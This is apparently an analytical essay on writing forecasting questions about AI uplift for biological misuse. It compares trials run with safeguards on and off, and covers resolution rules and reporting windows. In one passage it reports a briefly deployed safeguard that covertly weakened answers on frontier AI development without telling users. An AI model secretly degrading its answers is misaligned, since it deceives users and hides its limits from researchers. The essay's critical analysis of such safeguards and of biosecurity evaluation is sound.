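In the earlier example of 100 novices, 40% succeeded with the model and 20% without it. Suppose the model was tested with its safeguards off, and researchers repeat the trial with the deployed version. Refusals leave half of the AI group with no useful help, so those participants succeed at the control group's rate of 20%. The other half still succeed at 40%. The AI group's overall success rate is then 30%, and its ratio to the control group's rate falls from 2 to 1.5. A question about whether the model doubles the success rate would resolve YES on the first trial and NO on the repeat, although only the safeguards changed.

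Refusals can also waste time. If the participants who got no help spent so long trying to get it that only 10% of them succeeded at the task, the overall success rate would be 25% and the ratio would be 1.25. If refusals wasted enough time, people using the deployed product could even do worse than people using only the internet.

### The RAND and OpenAI trials of 2024

RAND's and OpenAI's trials from early 2024 are now mainly of historical interest as evidence about AI, but they show how much a trial's results depend on which version of a model it tests.

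*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes RAND's trial. In the main comparison, 12 teams of three each had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to plan an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two unnamed models, LLM A or LLM B, with its safeguards in place.

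Experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and for operational feasibility. The viability score was the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), so a low score on either reduced it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. A plan with scores of 1 and 9, for example, gets 3 instead of 5.

Plans from the internet-only teams averaged 3.52, those made with LLM A 3.64 and those made with LLM B 2.96. Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.64). The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

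LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its teams went back to searching the internet. One team found the model "hard to even use as a research assistant". LLM B refused less often, but its safeguards slowed down its teams, who also had to check its answers.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models' capability. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that these products added little for these teams, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered.

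Partway through the study, the researchers tried to address this by adding a team with extensive experience of language models, because other teams were struggling with the safety features (Walsh 2024, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). That team's plan got the highest score, 5.24, but Mouton and colleagues attribute this to diligent reading of the scientific literature rather than to the model. The plan also skipped the group review, in which the other plans lost more than half a point on average. The score of one exceptional team therefore can't show how much the safeguards limited the model's help.

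OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested two versions of GPT-4. The participants, 50 biology experts with PhDs and 50 students, answered five sets of research questions about creating biological threats. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a research-only version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students with GPT-4 used the standard version.

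| Participants | Version of GPT-4 | Gain in accuracy (out of 10) | Gain in completeness (out of 10) | Conversations with a refusal or technical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Research-only, without refusals | 0.88 | 0.82 | About 1% |
| Students | Standard | 0.25 | 0.41 | About 10% |

None of the gains was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With about 25 people in each arm, the study could detect only very large effects.

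The experts' larger gain could have come from the lack of refusals in their version or from their expertise. Some students spent considerable time dealing with the standard version's safeguards, but experts also know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. OpenAI would have had to test both versions on both groups to separate the two explanations.

The research-only version also differed in ways that had little to do with safety. It wrote longer lists, gave more statistics and was more likely to cite web pages, some of which did not exist. A version without safeguards may therefore differ from the deployed one in more than its refusals. OpenAI warned that the experts' gain might not occur with public versions.

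Suppose a forecasting question had asked whether GPT-4 would raise average accuracy in this study by at least half a point. The experts' result points to YES and the students' to NO. If the question specified neither the version nor the participants, an administrator would have no basis for choosing between the two results.

### What later trials tested

Anthropic ran its planning trials on a version of Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards off because it believes trusted testers need such a version to measure the most the technology can do. The public version has classifiers that block a narrow class of harmful information. The trials' positive results are good evidence that Opus 4 needed safeguards, but they can't show whether the safeguards worked.

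Active Site's laboratory trial also used models without safety classifiers, so classifiers can't explain its null result. But Hong and colleagues don't say the models never refused, and they caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Newer models, better tools or more skilled users might achieve more.

The Scale AI and SecureBio study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested models from several developers with safeguards in place. Participants used most of them through the researchers' own platform, where the filters may not have matched those in each developer's app. Claude Opus 4 was available in this study, Active Site's study and Anthropic's study, under different safeguards in each. A question about "uplift from Claude Opus 4" that doesn't specify the safeguards could therefore be resolved using any of the three.

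Ten of the 57 novices, mostly from non-scientific backgrounds, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using AI and working without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They typically completed one coding task each, with or without AI. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours.

Access to AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4-fold. The paper's 4.16-fold figure is higher, apparently because it is an odds ratio. A question about whether AI "at least quadruples" accuracy could therefore resolve either way unless its author specified the measure.

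The gain varied by task. On the Virology Capabilities Test, participants scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. On a long virology task, they scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, which probably removed much of the advantage of having a model.

Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. Part of the novices' advantage may come from extra time, since the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on tests such as the virology one.

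The researchers conclude that safeguards did little to stop participants, because 89.6% of those with AI gave no indication of difficulty overcoming them. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from an automated analysis of written comments, and a participant who didn't mention a problem may still have had one. The same analysis found signs of AI refusals in the comments of 24.7% of participants with AI and 22.1% of control participants, who weren't supposed to be using AI. The method evidently wasn't good at detecting refusals. Many of the questions also covered ordinary biology, which there is little reason for safeguards to block.

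Refusals had a clearer effect when the models worked alone. On the long virology task, two of the four models tested refused most or all of the requests, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. The models' average score therefore reflects how often they refused as well as their knowledge. A question that resolves on a benchmark score instead of a human trial is also affected by the tested models' safeguards.

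### What each result supports

The table shows what an otherwise sound trial can establish about the model's capability and about the product.

| | Uplift found | No uplift found |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards on** | The model can add at least this much, and the safeguards at the time of testing did not prevent it. *Example: the Scale AI and SecureBio study* | The product added little for these participants. The model may be able to add more. *Examples: RAND's trial, OpenAI's students* |
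| **Safeguards off** | The model can add this much. The product may add as much, less or nothing. *Example: Anthropic's planning trials* | The model added little even without these safeguards, so the product probably adds no more. *Examples: OpenAI's experts, Active Site's trial* |

The two most common mistakes are taking a null result with safeguards on as proof that the model is harmless, and taking a positive result with safeguards off as proof that the public already has dangerous help. Both confuse what the model can do without safeguards with how much it helps users when safeguards are on.

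A null result with safeguards off can answer both questions only if the trial was large enough to detect uplift. The experts in OpenAI's trial gained 0.88 points, which may have been a real benefit that 50 people were too few to confirm. Active Site's trial was also too imprecise to rule out a benefit. Both trials belong in the table under "no uplift found", although uplift may have been present in either.

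Finding uplift with safeguards on is the most informative result because it answers both questions for the task tested. Its weakness is that the task may be a harmless exercise, which may never trigger a classifier.

### Why "the deployed version" needs a date

Anthropic has begun to sell what it describes as two configurations of the same model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, describes the same arrangement.

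The safeguards affect measured performance. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 scores 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, and Fable 5.1 scores 55.8% with its public safeguards on. When the safeguards intervened on tests like this one, an older Claude model completed the task. A question about whether the model scores at least 60% would resolve YES based on the Mythos 5.1 score and NO based on the Fable 5.1 score.

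The name "Mythos 5.1" covers more than one set of safeguards. Life scientists who pass Anthropic's vetting get safeguards designed for professional research, while the restrictions on other subjects remain. Anthropic ran its own cybersecurity evaluations of Mythos 5.1 with the cybersecurity safeguards off. A vetted biology laboratory and Anthropic could therefore both report trials of Mythos 5.1 but have tested versions with different safeguards.

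Safeguards also change after release. By September 2026, Anthropic had adjusted the biology classifiers on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 so that they intervened 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine than at Fable 5's release in June. Researchers running the same elementary biology trial with Fable 5 in June and again in September could have found more uplift the second time, even with no change to the model.

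More advanced questions, those about research and development in the life sciences, still go to Anthropic's Opus models. So if Active Site repeated its laboratory tasks with the deployed version of Fable 5.1, an Opus model could provide much of the help, even though the tasks are low-risk.

Safeguards can change within days. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic reversed one of Fable 5's original safeguards within 48 hours. The safeguard would have weakened some answers to requests for help with developing frontier AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic recorded the change in a revised system card.

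A safeguard that covertly weakens a model's answers is harder for researchers to account for than one that openly refuses. Their logs would contain no refusals to count, and they could mistake a weakened answer for the limit of what the model knows.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't undo this or recall the copies. A version tested without safeguards is therefore close to what a determined person could use, and a null result from the original version is weak reassurance. But many people use open-weight models through a company's website, which may add its own filters, so anyone writing a question about the deployed version has to name the provider.

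### Which version a question should name

The main argument for naming a safeguards-off version is that it comes closer to the model's full capability. If the people and the task stay the same, the result is also a rough upper limit on what the deployed product adds. The result stays current longer because changing a classifier doesn't change the underlying model's capabilities, though a successor model can still make it outdated. Developers also rely on such tests. For example, Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1, not Fable 5.1, when it judged whether the model had reached its next risk tier for chemical and biological weapons.

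OpenAI's research-only GPT-4 could not browse the internet or use data-analysis tools, so even the experts' results are an incomplete upper limit on what a fully equipped model could offer. The larger practical problem is that researchers usually need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model without its safeguards, so fewer studies will qualify and the developer can influence which ones take place.

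Testing the deployed version gives a closer measure of present risk, since it shows what an ordinary customer could get during the months of testing. Independent researchers can also access this version without special permission. But the result becomes outdated whenever the developer changes the safeguards, and a null result doesn't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or the safeguards blocked it.

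Much of the disagreement is about who the attacker is likely to be. People who expect a skilled, patient attacker to defeat the safeguards will care most about capability, while those who worry about impulsive amateurs will care more about the deployed version, because a few refusals may be enough to make an amateur give up. The trials don't settle this, because their models and tasks were too different for a fair comparison. RAND's teams often went back to ordinary searches when a model refused, while few participants in the Scale AI and SecureBio study mentioned any difficulty.

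The safeguards-off version is the better choice for a question about AI progress. The question's resolution criteria could read: "The AI group must have used Model A with at least its biological misuse classifiers switched off. The researchers or the developer must state which safeguards remained. Results from the publicly deployed version do not count."

If the question resolves NO by default, its author could relax the last sentence and let a doubling that occurs despite the safeguards count towards YES, since it still shows that the model can provide one. This would be unfair in a question that is annulled when no study qualifies, because a doubling with the public version would resolve the question YES, while a null result would annul it.

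For a question about what the public can do with AI, the criteria could read: "The AI group must have used Model A as its developer offered it to ordinary customers on the days of testing, with the same safeguards. Versions reserved for vetted users do not count. If the safeguards redirected a request to another model, that model's answer counts as part of the product. Later changes to the safeguards do not affect the resolution."

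It is better to compare the tested version's safeguards with those deployed at the time of testing than with those deployed at publication. If they had to match at publication, a minor adjustment to a classifier during the months of analysis could disqualify an otherwise sound trial.

A question writer interested in both the model's capability and the deployed product can ask a separate question about each, with the same task, threshold and deadline, and require a study that tests both versions. If forecasters gave a 40% chance of a doubling with safeguards off and 15% with them on, readers would see how much protection the forecasters expected from the safeguards. They couldn't see that difference in the forecast for a single question that accepted either version.

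## Questions tied to one model or one study

Even when a question specifies the safeguards, its answer depends on which study happens to appear. The question writer can reduce that uncertainty by naming a model or a study in advance. A model-specific question covers one model or snapshot and can resolve on any suitable test of it. A study-specific question resolves on the result of one planned or ongoing study, whichever models the researchers used.

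### How to write a model-specific question

Suppose an author wants to know whether Model A, from the invented timeline, at least doubles novices' success at a laboratory task. The author first specifies the snapshot and the safeguards, for example "the build of Model A dated 1 February 2026, with its biological misuse classifiers switched off". A later update to Model A then can't change what the question covers. But a trial of the updated build won't count, so naming a build makes sense only if the developer plans to keep it available or a team plans to test it.

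The author then has to define an acceptable test. Random assignment, a control group with internet access but no AI, and one named outcome would prevent most arguments, but the criteria also need a minimum group size. Suppose the model makes no difference, and 20% of novices succeed with or without it. With ten people per group, the AI group would still show at least a doubling about 21% of the time, by luck alone. With 50 per group, this would happen about 6% of the time. (Both figures treat a trial in which nobody in the control group succeeds as showing no doubling.)

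However, a minimum of 50 would exclude most tests of a single model. OpenAI's GPT-4 study, Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview and the Los Alamos pilot were all too small. RAND didn't name its models, so its trial couldn't resolve a question about a named one. The larger biology trials let participants use several models. A question about one model will therefore often depend on a test that the developer designs, pays for and may choose not to publish.

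Anthropic retired the Claude models used in the biology trials about a year after releasing them, so questions tied to one model need a rule for retirement. If researchers finished testing before the model was retired, their result should count whenever it comes out. If the developer retires the model before anyone has started a trial, the administrator can close the question early, unless the developer will restore access.

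For most models, the likeliest outcome is that nobody runs an acceptable trial at all. If the author wants to learn about the model rather than about research schedules, annulment suits this case better than a default NO. The criteria could read:

"This question resolves YES if the first published study that meets the following conditions finds that novices with Model A succeeded at least twice as often as the control group, and NO if it finds a lower ratio. The study must randomly assign at least 50 people to each group, use the 1 February 2026 build with its biological misuse classifiers off, and give the control group internet access without AI. Testing must end before the developer retires the build, unless the developer restores access for the study. If no such study is public by 31 December 2027, the administrator will annul the question."

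### Versioned snapshots

These criteria work only if researchers can obtain the named build and show that they used it. Paskov and colleagues use "versioned snapshots" for the experts' proposal that developers guarantee fixed versions and offer sensitive ones in secure environments. Developers would also give explicit identifiers to both models and system configurations.

The configuration identifier matters most to a question's author. The filters, hidden instructions and tools can change even when the dated build stays the same. An identifier for the whole system would let an administrator check whether the paper tested the same system by comparing one line in the criteria with one line in the paper.

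The proposal would require developers to keep a build running after most customers had left it, record every change to the system around it, and leave its safeguards unchanged. A developer that found a way around a filter would normally fix the filter at once, but doing so midway through a trial would change what participants were using. Leaving the flaw in place is safer in a secure environment, although a trial like Active Site's would need to give access to dozens of novices, not just a few researchers.

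Outsiders also can't see which build handles their requests. Paskov and colleagues point to emerging research on verification as a possible solution. Until these methods are routine, the administrator has to trust the developer's records. Snapshots don't make a trial more likely either, so the question's author still needs a rule for resolving the question if nobody tests the model.

### The survey on Active Site's trial

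When a question is tied to one study, no one has to search for a test that qualifies to resolve it. The Forecasting Research Institute used this design for Active Site's laboratory trial. Before the results were in, it asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what percentage of novices in each trial group would complete all three core tasks.

| | Median forecast or result without AI | Median forecast or result with AI | Ratio |
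|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8.2% | 16.2% | 1.98 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The median biosecurity expert's forecasts fell between those of the other two groups of forecasters. Most respondents overestimated both success rates, and the error was larger for the AI group. A forecast of 27% means about 21 successes among the 77 people with AI, but only four succeeded. The trial's planners had been further off. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate effects in social science experiments.

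Superforecasters came closest to the result and virologists were furthest from it, but the evidence for a real difference in skill is weak. The institute compared virologists with everyone else, and superforecasters with all the experts, on both forecasts. None of the four differences reached conventional statistical significance. The virologists' higher forecast for the AI group came closest (p = 0.065).

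The institute also drew repeated random samples from its own respondents (bootstrapping). In more than 75% of these samples, superforecasters gave the lowest medians, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. The institute regards this order as robust, but it may have differed in up to a quarter of the samples.

There was also only one trial, and a larger sample of forecasters would not fix that. Because few novices succeeded, the group with the lowest forecasts was bound to look the most accurate, whether its members understood laboratory work or were just cautious. If 30% of the control group had succeeded, the virologists would have looked the most accurate.

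The ranking could also have been different if the question had asked about uplift instead of success rates. The virologists' medians imply a ratio of 1.33, which is closer to the observed 0.79 than the superforecasters' 1.98. The ratio of two medians need not match any individual's forecast, so this doesn't prove that the virologists understood the effect of AI better.

The institute scored people on 12 questions and selected the 15 most accurate, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. All 12 questions were about one trial, so they provide less evidence of accuracy than questions about 12 separate trials would. Anyone who overrated the novices in this trial was likely to be wrong on several questions at once.

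Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents completed a follow-up, in which they learned the results. The institute asked them again about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. "Human-caused" included laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

By the institute's count, 26 forecasters lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, although its summary describes most as lowering them slightly. Only six of the 15 most accurate forecasters lowered theirs, although that group's median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

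### What a trial under way settles

Active Site had already enrolled its participants and registered the main outcome when it approached the institute. Respondents therefore didn't have to guess whether anyone would fund a trial, which outcome the researchers would choose or whether enough volunteers would enrol. The question also didn't need a definition of "frontier model", because the answer would apply to whatever models Active Site had supplied. Respondents forecast percentages, so a delay could not make the question resolve NO.

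Some doubt remained about the model version. Active Site added two new models during the trial, and descriptions of the safeguards differ slightly. The institute says some relevant models had their biosecurity safeguards removed, while Hong and colleagues report that the models had no safety classifiers enabled. A respondent who expected some models to keep their safeguards might have forecast a lower success rate.

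Registration also doesn't prevent changes to the measurements. The threshold for virus production was lowered to a fifth of the original, which could only have increased the number of successes, so the respondents' overestimates would have been at least as large under the original threshold. Changing the statistical test didn't affect the percentages, but it could affect the answer to a question about statistical significance.

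The question writer must also specify which participants count. The 5.2% rate covers everyone assigned to the AI group, including people who dropped out. If all four successful participants were among the 64 who attended regularly, the rate for regular attenders would be 6.3%.

Later work can also revise parts of a result. In the original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for the DNA task requested the correct ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 33 had used the correct DNA fragments in their last attempt. The trial's main outcome stayed the same, but a question about this step could resolve differently depending on when it was resolved.

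The names attached to a study can change, so a registration number is a safer way to identify it. Active Site was formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, and a question written early in the trial might have used the old name, which the organisation had dropped by the time the paper came out. The interview study by Paskov and colleagues also appeared under two titles. The earlier title was that of a RAND working paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

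A rule for a trial like Active Site's could read: "The answer is the percentage of all people assigned to the AI group who achieved the registered main outcome, as stated in the first public report. Changes count if the researchers made them before learning which participants had used AI. Later reanalyses do not count." The question writer would still need to set a deadline for the report and a rule for what happens if the researchers never publish the trial.

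On an open platform, the question's author should also stop accepting forecasts before the researchers learn the results. Study participants know how their own work went, and staff may hear about the overall result months before the public does.

### Forecasts of a repeated trial

In both surveys, the institute asked about future repeats of the trial. After learning the 2025 result, the median respondent expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5% for 2026 and from 8% to 15% for 2030.

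The 2026 range is very narrow for a trial of this size. In an AI group of 77, the only possible result between 6% and 7.5% is five successes, or 6.5%. Even if each participant had exactly a 7% chance of success, there would be between two and nine successes (2.6% to 11.7% of the group) about 93% of the time. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Respondents may have agreed closely on the most likely outcome without being confident that it would occur, so a question's author should ask each forecaster for a range as well as a single number.

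These forecasts are conditional on a repeat taking place. The institute told respondents to assume the same design, tasks and sample size, but with "updated" models. That settles a good deal, but several features could still change:

| Feature | 2025 trial | Possible change in a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 81% undergraduates, half from biology-related fields | More people from other fields |
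| Virus-production threshold | Lowered after the last session | The original threshold or a new one |
| Training in AI use | Four hours | Longer or more specialised training |
| Control group | AI tools and AI-written search answers blocked | AI-written search answers allowed |
| Models | Three developers' models, with new releases added | Other developers, biology-specific models or one fixed snapshot |
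| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off | Classifiers on, or off for only some models |

The first four rows should stay unchanged if the aim is to compare results over time. The last two show that "updated models" is ambiguous. It could mean the best models on the first day, everything the three developers release during the trial, or systems that can plan and carry out computer tasks by themselves. Respondents who pictured different systems were answering different questions, which a question writer could prevent by requiring the highest-scoring general model from each of the same three developers on the first day, with classifiers off, and by stating whether later releases can be added.

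Researchers also have good reasons to change a design. Active Site has committed to "repeating and refining" its method, and a longer trial or an easier task might measure uplift more precisely. But each refinement makes it harder to tell whether a higher success rate comes from better models.

A repeat of the 2025 trial appears to be under way. MATS's *Active Site*, an undated page from a research training programme, mentions data expected from "a new 2026 novice uplift study". Active Site's job advertisement, *Research Protocol Technician*, offered people with minimal biology experience eight-week positions from 26 June to 21 August 2026, almost exactly the same calendar dates as the 2025 trial. A second advertisement with the same title covers 24 September to 20 November.

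The participants may differ from those in 2025. In *Summer Humanities Fellow*, Active Site sought people with humanities degrees to work "with or without an AI". Its *Molecular Biology Associate* describes what seems to be a separate DNA assembly project that lasts up to 16 weeks and ends in December.

A question about "the 2026 repeat" could mean the summer round, the autumn round or both. The question writer could specify that the first round to begin counts, or the combined result if Active Site publishes only that. The year should refer to when testing takes place, because if publication again took 180 days, the summer result would come out in mid-February 2027 and the autumn result in mid-May.

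If no repeat takes place, the administrator should annul the question, since there is no success rate to compare with the forecast. For the 2030 question, the criteria could state, "If no trial with the same core tasks, length and type of participants begins by 31 December 2030, the administrator will annul the question." Annulment could still distort the forecasts. If funders pay for a repeat only when new models look especially capable, a forecast conditional on a repeat will be higher than one for an average year.

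### What a clean answer leaves out

A question about one study is easier to resolve partly because it makes no claim about newer models. Active Site's result was still 5.2% in late 2026. However, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models coped better with poorly written requests, and they think future trials could find greater uplift.

Statistical modelling might eventually help. The MATS page lists an example project that would combine data from the 2025 and 2026 trials to estimate how participants would have performed with a different model. The researchers would test those estimates against real results they had set aside. Without such a test, an estimate could not replace a new trial in a question's criteria.

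The supply of studies also limits study-specific questions. Only seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with experts aimed to measure misuse by attackers, and when the experts suggested other researchers, many were already on the team's list. A platform that relied on study-specific questions would go long periods without new ones, and their subjects would depend on what a few teams chose to study.

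A more basic objection is that forecasters answering these questions are predicting a study's results rather than real-world risk. An expert can understand bioweapons risk well and still misjudge how many Boston-area novices will finish three tasks in eight weeks. Active Site also supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route to misuse doesn't rule out uplift on others.

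The institute tested this objection by asking how various results from a 2026 repeat of the trial would change respondents' forecasts of a large outbreak. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% succeeded while the control group stayed at 5%, and 1.3% if half of the AI group succeeded. The forecasts rose in all three groups of respondents. Most respondents thought success in the trial was strongly related to the ability to construct an influenza virus, but less strongly related to outbreaks, which also depend on whether anyone tries to cause one.

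The respondents evidently thought the trial measured something relevant, but they reacted less to the real result than their hypothetical answers might suggest. In the hypothetical case, reducing the AI group's success from 25% to 5% cut the median risk by more than half. The median respondent had expected the real figure to be 27%. After respondents learned it was 5.2%, the median risk fell by only a third, and 39 of the 65 didn't lower their forecasts. The hypothetical results, however, concerned newer models. People may also exaggerate the importance of a result when a survey shows them several versions of it in a row.

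The outbreak forecasts also can't show which respondents were right about the link. If no outbreak occurs in 2028, a forecast of 0.3% gets a Brier score of 0.000009 and a forecast of 0.7% gets 0.000049, a negligible difference. The survey records what informed people believe a trial implies, but those beliefs are unlikely to be tested soon.

The objection is therefore correct about what a study-specific question can establish, but the answer can still be useful. Righetti argues in his post for METR that Active Site's trial established a baseline for novices' ability, which experts had disagreed about, and that predictions recorded beforehand helped people interpret the result. A question writer can get the same benefit by asking for two forecasts before the data arrive, one of the trial's result and one of the wider risk under each possible result. Readers can then see how much the forecasters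 think the trial matters, and the forecasters can't change their view of its importance after learning the result.

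## Reporting windows, rolling questions and fallback rules

A question about one trial ends when the researchers publish their result. To follow uplift over several years, a platform needs a question it can ask again about new studies and new models. The question writer also has to decide what happens if a result comes late or never comes.

### Separate dates for testing and publication

The invented question set one deadline for both data collection and publication. A reporting window gives researchers a later deadline for publication. The trial of Model A ended in May 2026 and was published on 1 February 2027. If the question had asked for a study that finished testing by 31 December 2026 and was published by 31 December 2027, it would have resolved YES.

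Question writers should base the length of the reporting window on observed publication lags. Among the main biology trials, only Active Site's has an exact figure, 180 days, but model ages give an upper limit for others. Without early access, researchers can't finish testing a model before its release, so the publication lag can't exceed the model's age at publication. By this limit, the lag was under ten months for the Scale AI and SecureBio study and about a year or less for the Los Alamos pilot.

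Of the 40 studies that Iacono audited, half had a model age of 281 days or less, and three quarters had one of 478 days or less. A reporting window of 281 days would therefore have been long enough for at least half of the studies, and a window of 478 days for at least three quarters. But all these figures come from published work and leave out teams that are still writing, so typical lags may be longer.

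The next table shows the trade-off with invented numbers. In this example, three in 16 studies are never published, the same share as in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues. Of the rest, 50% come out within six months of the end of testing, 75% within nine, 90% within 12 and 97% within 18. The study finishes on the last day of a six-month testing window.

| Reporting window | Chance that the study counts | Longest wait from the start of testing |
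|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6 months |
| 6 months | 41% | 12 months |
| 9 months | 61% | 15 months |
| 12 months | 73% | 18 months |
| 18 months | 79% | 24 months |

Extending the reporting window from six months to 12 adds 32 percentage points, while extending it from 12 to 18 adds only six. On these numbers, 12 months is a sensible window.

The longer wait matters less if the administrator resolves each question as soon as the first qualifying study appears, because only questions without a study then run to the end of the window. But this rule favours whichever kind of result researchers publish faster. If positive results take four months to write up and null results take ten, the positive study decides the answer even when both teams finished on the same day. Using the largest study instead would avoid this, but the administrator would have to wait until the window closed to know which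 one that was.

Slow resolution also delays learning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) counts the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting, because nobody can check forecasters' accuracy without them. With a new question every six months and a 12-month reporting window, forecasters might have to predict three more rounds before the first one resolved. After that initial delay, two rounds would resolve each year, as with a shorter window.

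### How a rolling question works

A rolling question asks the same thing at fixed intervals, each time about the models current in that interval. The author writes the rules once, and only the dates change:

1. Fix the task, the type of participant, the control group, the outcome and the threshold for every round.
2. Write a rule that selects the eligible models, for example by their position on a named public index on a set date.
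3. Set a testing window, and say which round a study belongs to if it runs across the boundary between two.
4. Set a reporting window.
5. Say which study counts if several qualify, and what happens if none does.

A minimum score on the index suits trials better than the simplest selection rule, which is to take the top model. Leading models have typically held the top score for about seven weeks, so an eight-week trial would often outlast its model's lead. Requiring the top model would also exclude a team that had chosen the second-best one. The author could instead accept any model that scores at least as high as the tenth-ranked model did on the set date, including models released after that date.

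The rule must also cover trials that offer several models. Requiring every model to be eligible could exclude a trial like Active Site's because its list included one older or smaller model. Accepting trials that offer at least one eligible model from the first day loses less evidence, although the result then describes access to the whole set of models.

Keeping the wording fixed is hard. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed shared libraries of tasks and standard control conditions so that different teams could produce comparable results. But *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* predicts that researchers will have to recalibrate scoring rubrics, thresholds and scenarios as ordinary capabilities improve. When a task becomes too easy, the platform can run the old and new versions side by side for one or two rounds to show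 how much of a change in results comes from the new task.

A rolling question also doesn't have to be yes-or-no. The Los Alamos researchers argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that uplift studies should describe how AI changes what people do, rather than test for uplift as a single binary result. A series that recorded both groups' success rates in each round would come closer to this and would show any drift in the control group.

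### Polymarket's monthly series

No forecasting platform appears to have run a rolling question on AI uplift, although a small or private series could easily go unnoticed. The nearest equivalent is the Forecasting Research Institute's pair of forecasts for 2026 and 2030 repeats of Active Site's trial. Those forecasts assumed "updated" models but included no rule for choosing them.

Polymarket runs rolling questions about AI models themselves, regularly asking which company will have the best model at the end of the month. According to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?*, the June 2026 round had 7,380 traders and a volume of $5 million. The market resolved based on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 30 June. The leaderboard ranks models by people's votes on their answers.

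Model turnover can't make this question unresolvable, because the answer is whichever company owns the top model at the set hour. A release on 29 June might change which company that is. The rules settle exact ties by alphabetical order of company name, which is arbitrary but known to traders in advance.

The precise wording still matters. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has top AI model end of June? (Style Control On)* describes a parallel market on a version of the leaderboard that adjusts for answer style, which could have a different leader. Copies of the rules also differ. For the June 2026 round, Polymarket Explorer orders models by rank and then by score, whereas Accrue's *Will Company F have the best AI model* uses the score alone. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* also uses the score alone for the October 2025 round. Both methods should usually pick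 the same company, but an administrator who relied on a copy could apply the wrong rule, so a series needs one authoritative text for each round.

If the leaderboard is offline at the set hour, the market with style control stays open until it is back online. If it never comes back, the market resolves on "another resolution source", which the rules don't name. Traders could reasonably argue for different replacements, so an uplift question should name its backup index at the start.

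A series of forecasting questions about uplift can select models the way Polymarket does, but a trial may produce only one result in a year, while leaderboard scores are available at any hour.

### Active Site's trial in a half-yearly series

Active Site's first session was on 26 June 2025 and its last on 22 August. With rounds that run from January to June and from July to December, the trial crosses a boundary. The result came out on 18 February 2026, and whether it counts depends on how the author assigns studies to rounds:

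| A study belongs to the round that contains | Round | Publication after the end of the round | Six-month reporting window | 12-month reporting window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its first session | January to June 2025 | 233 days | Too late | Counts |
| Its last session | July to December 2025 | 49 days | Counts | Counts |
| All its sessions | None | Not applicable | Never counts | Never counts |

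The last rule would exclude the largest laboratory trial so far because of, at most, three sessions in June. The rule looks natural, since a testing window is the period in which researchers must collect their data, but it would often exclude trials this way. If eight-week trials began on random days, almost a third would cross a boundary between half-yearly rounds.

Starting the reporting window at a trial's last session is the safest choice, because every team then has the full window after it finishes testing. Outsiders may know the date of the first session earlier, but if the window starts then, a long trial uses up part of it while participants are still working.

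Neither rule reliably spreads studies evenly. Active Site advertised eight-week positions for 26 June to 21 August 2026 and for 24 September to 20 November. If both were for repeats of the trial, counting by the last session would put them in the same round and leave the first half of 2026 empty. Counting by the first session would put one trial in each half-year, but only because the summer trial began five days before July. Rounds running from April to September would contain both summer trials in full, but the autumn trial would fall across two rounds.

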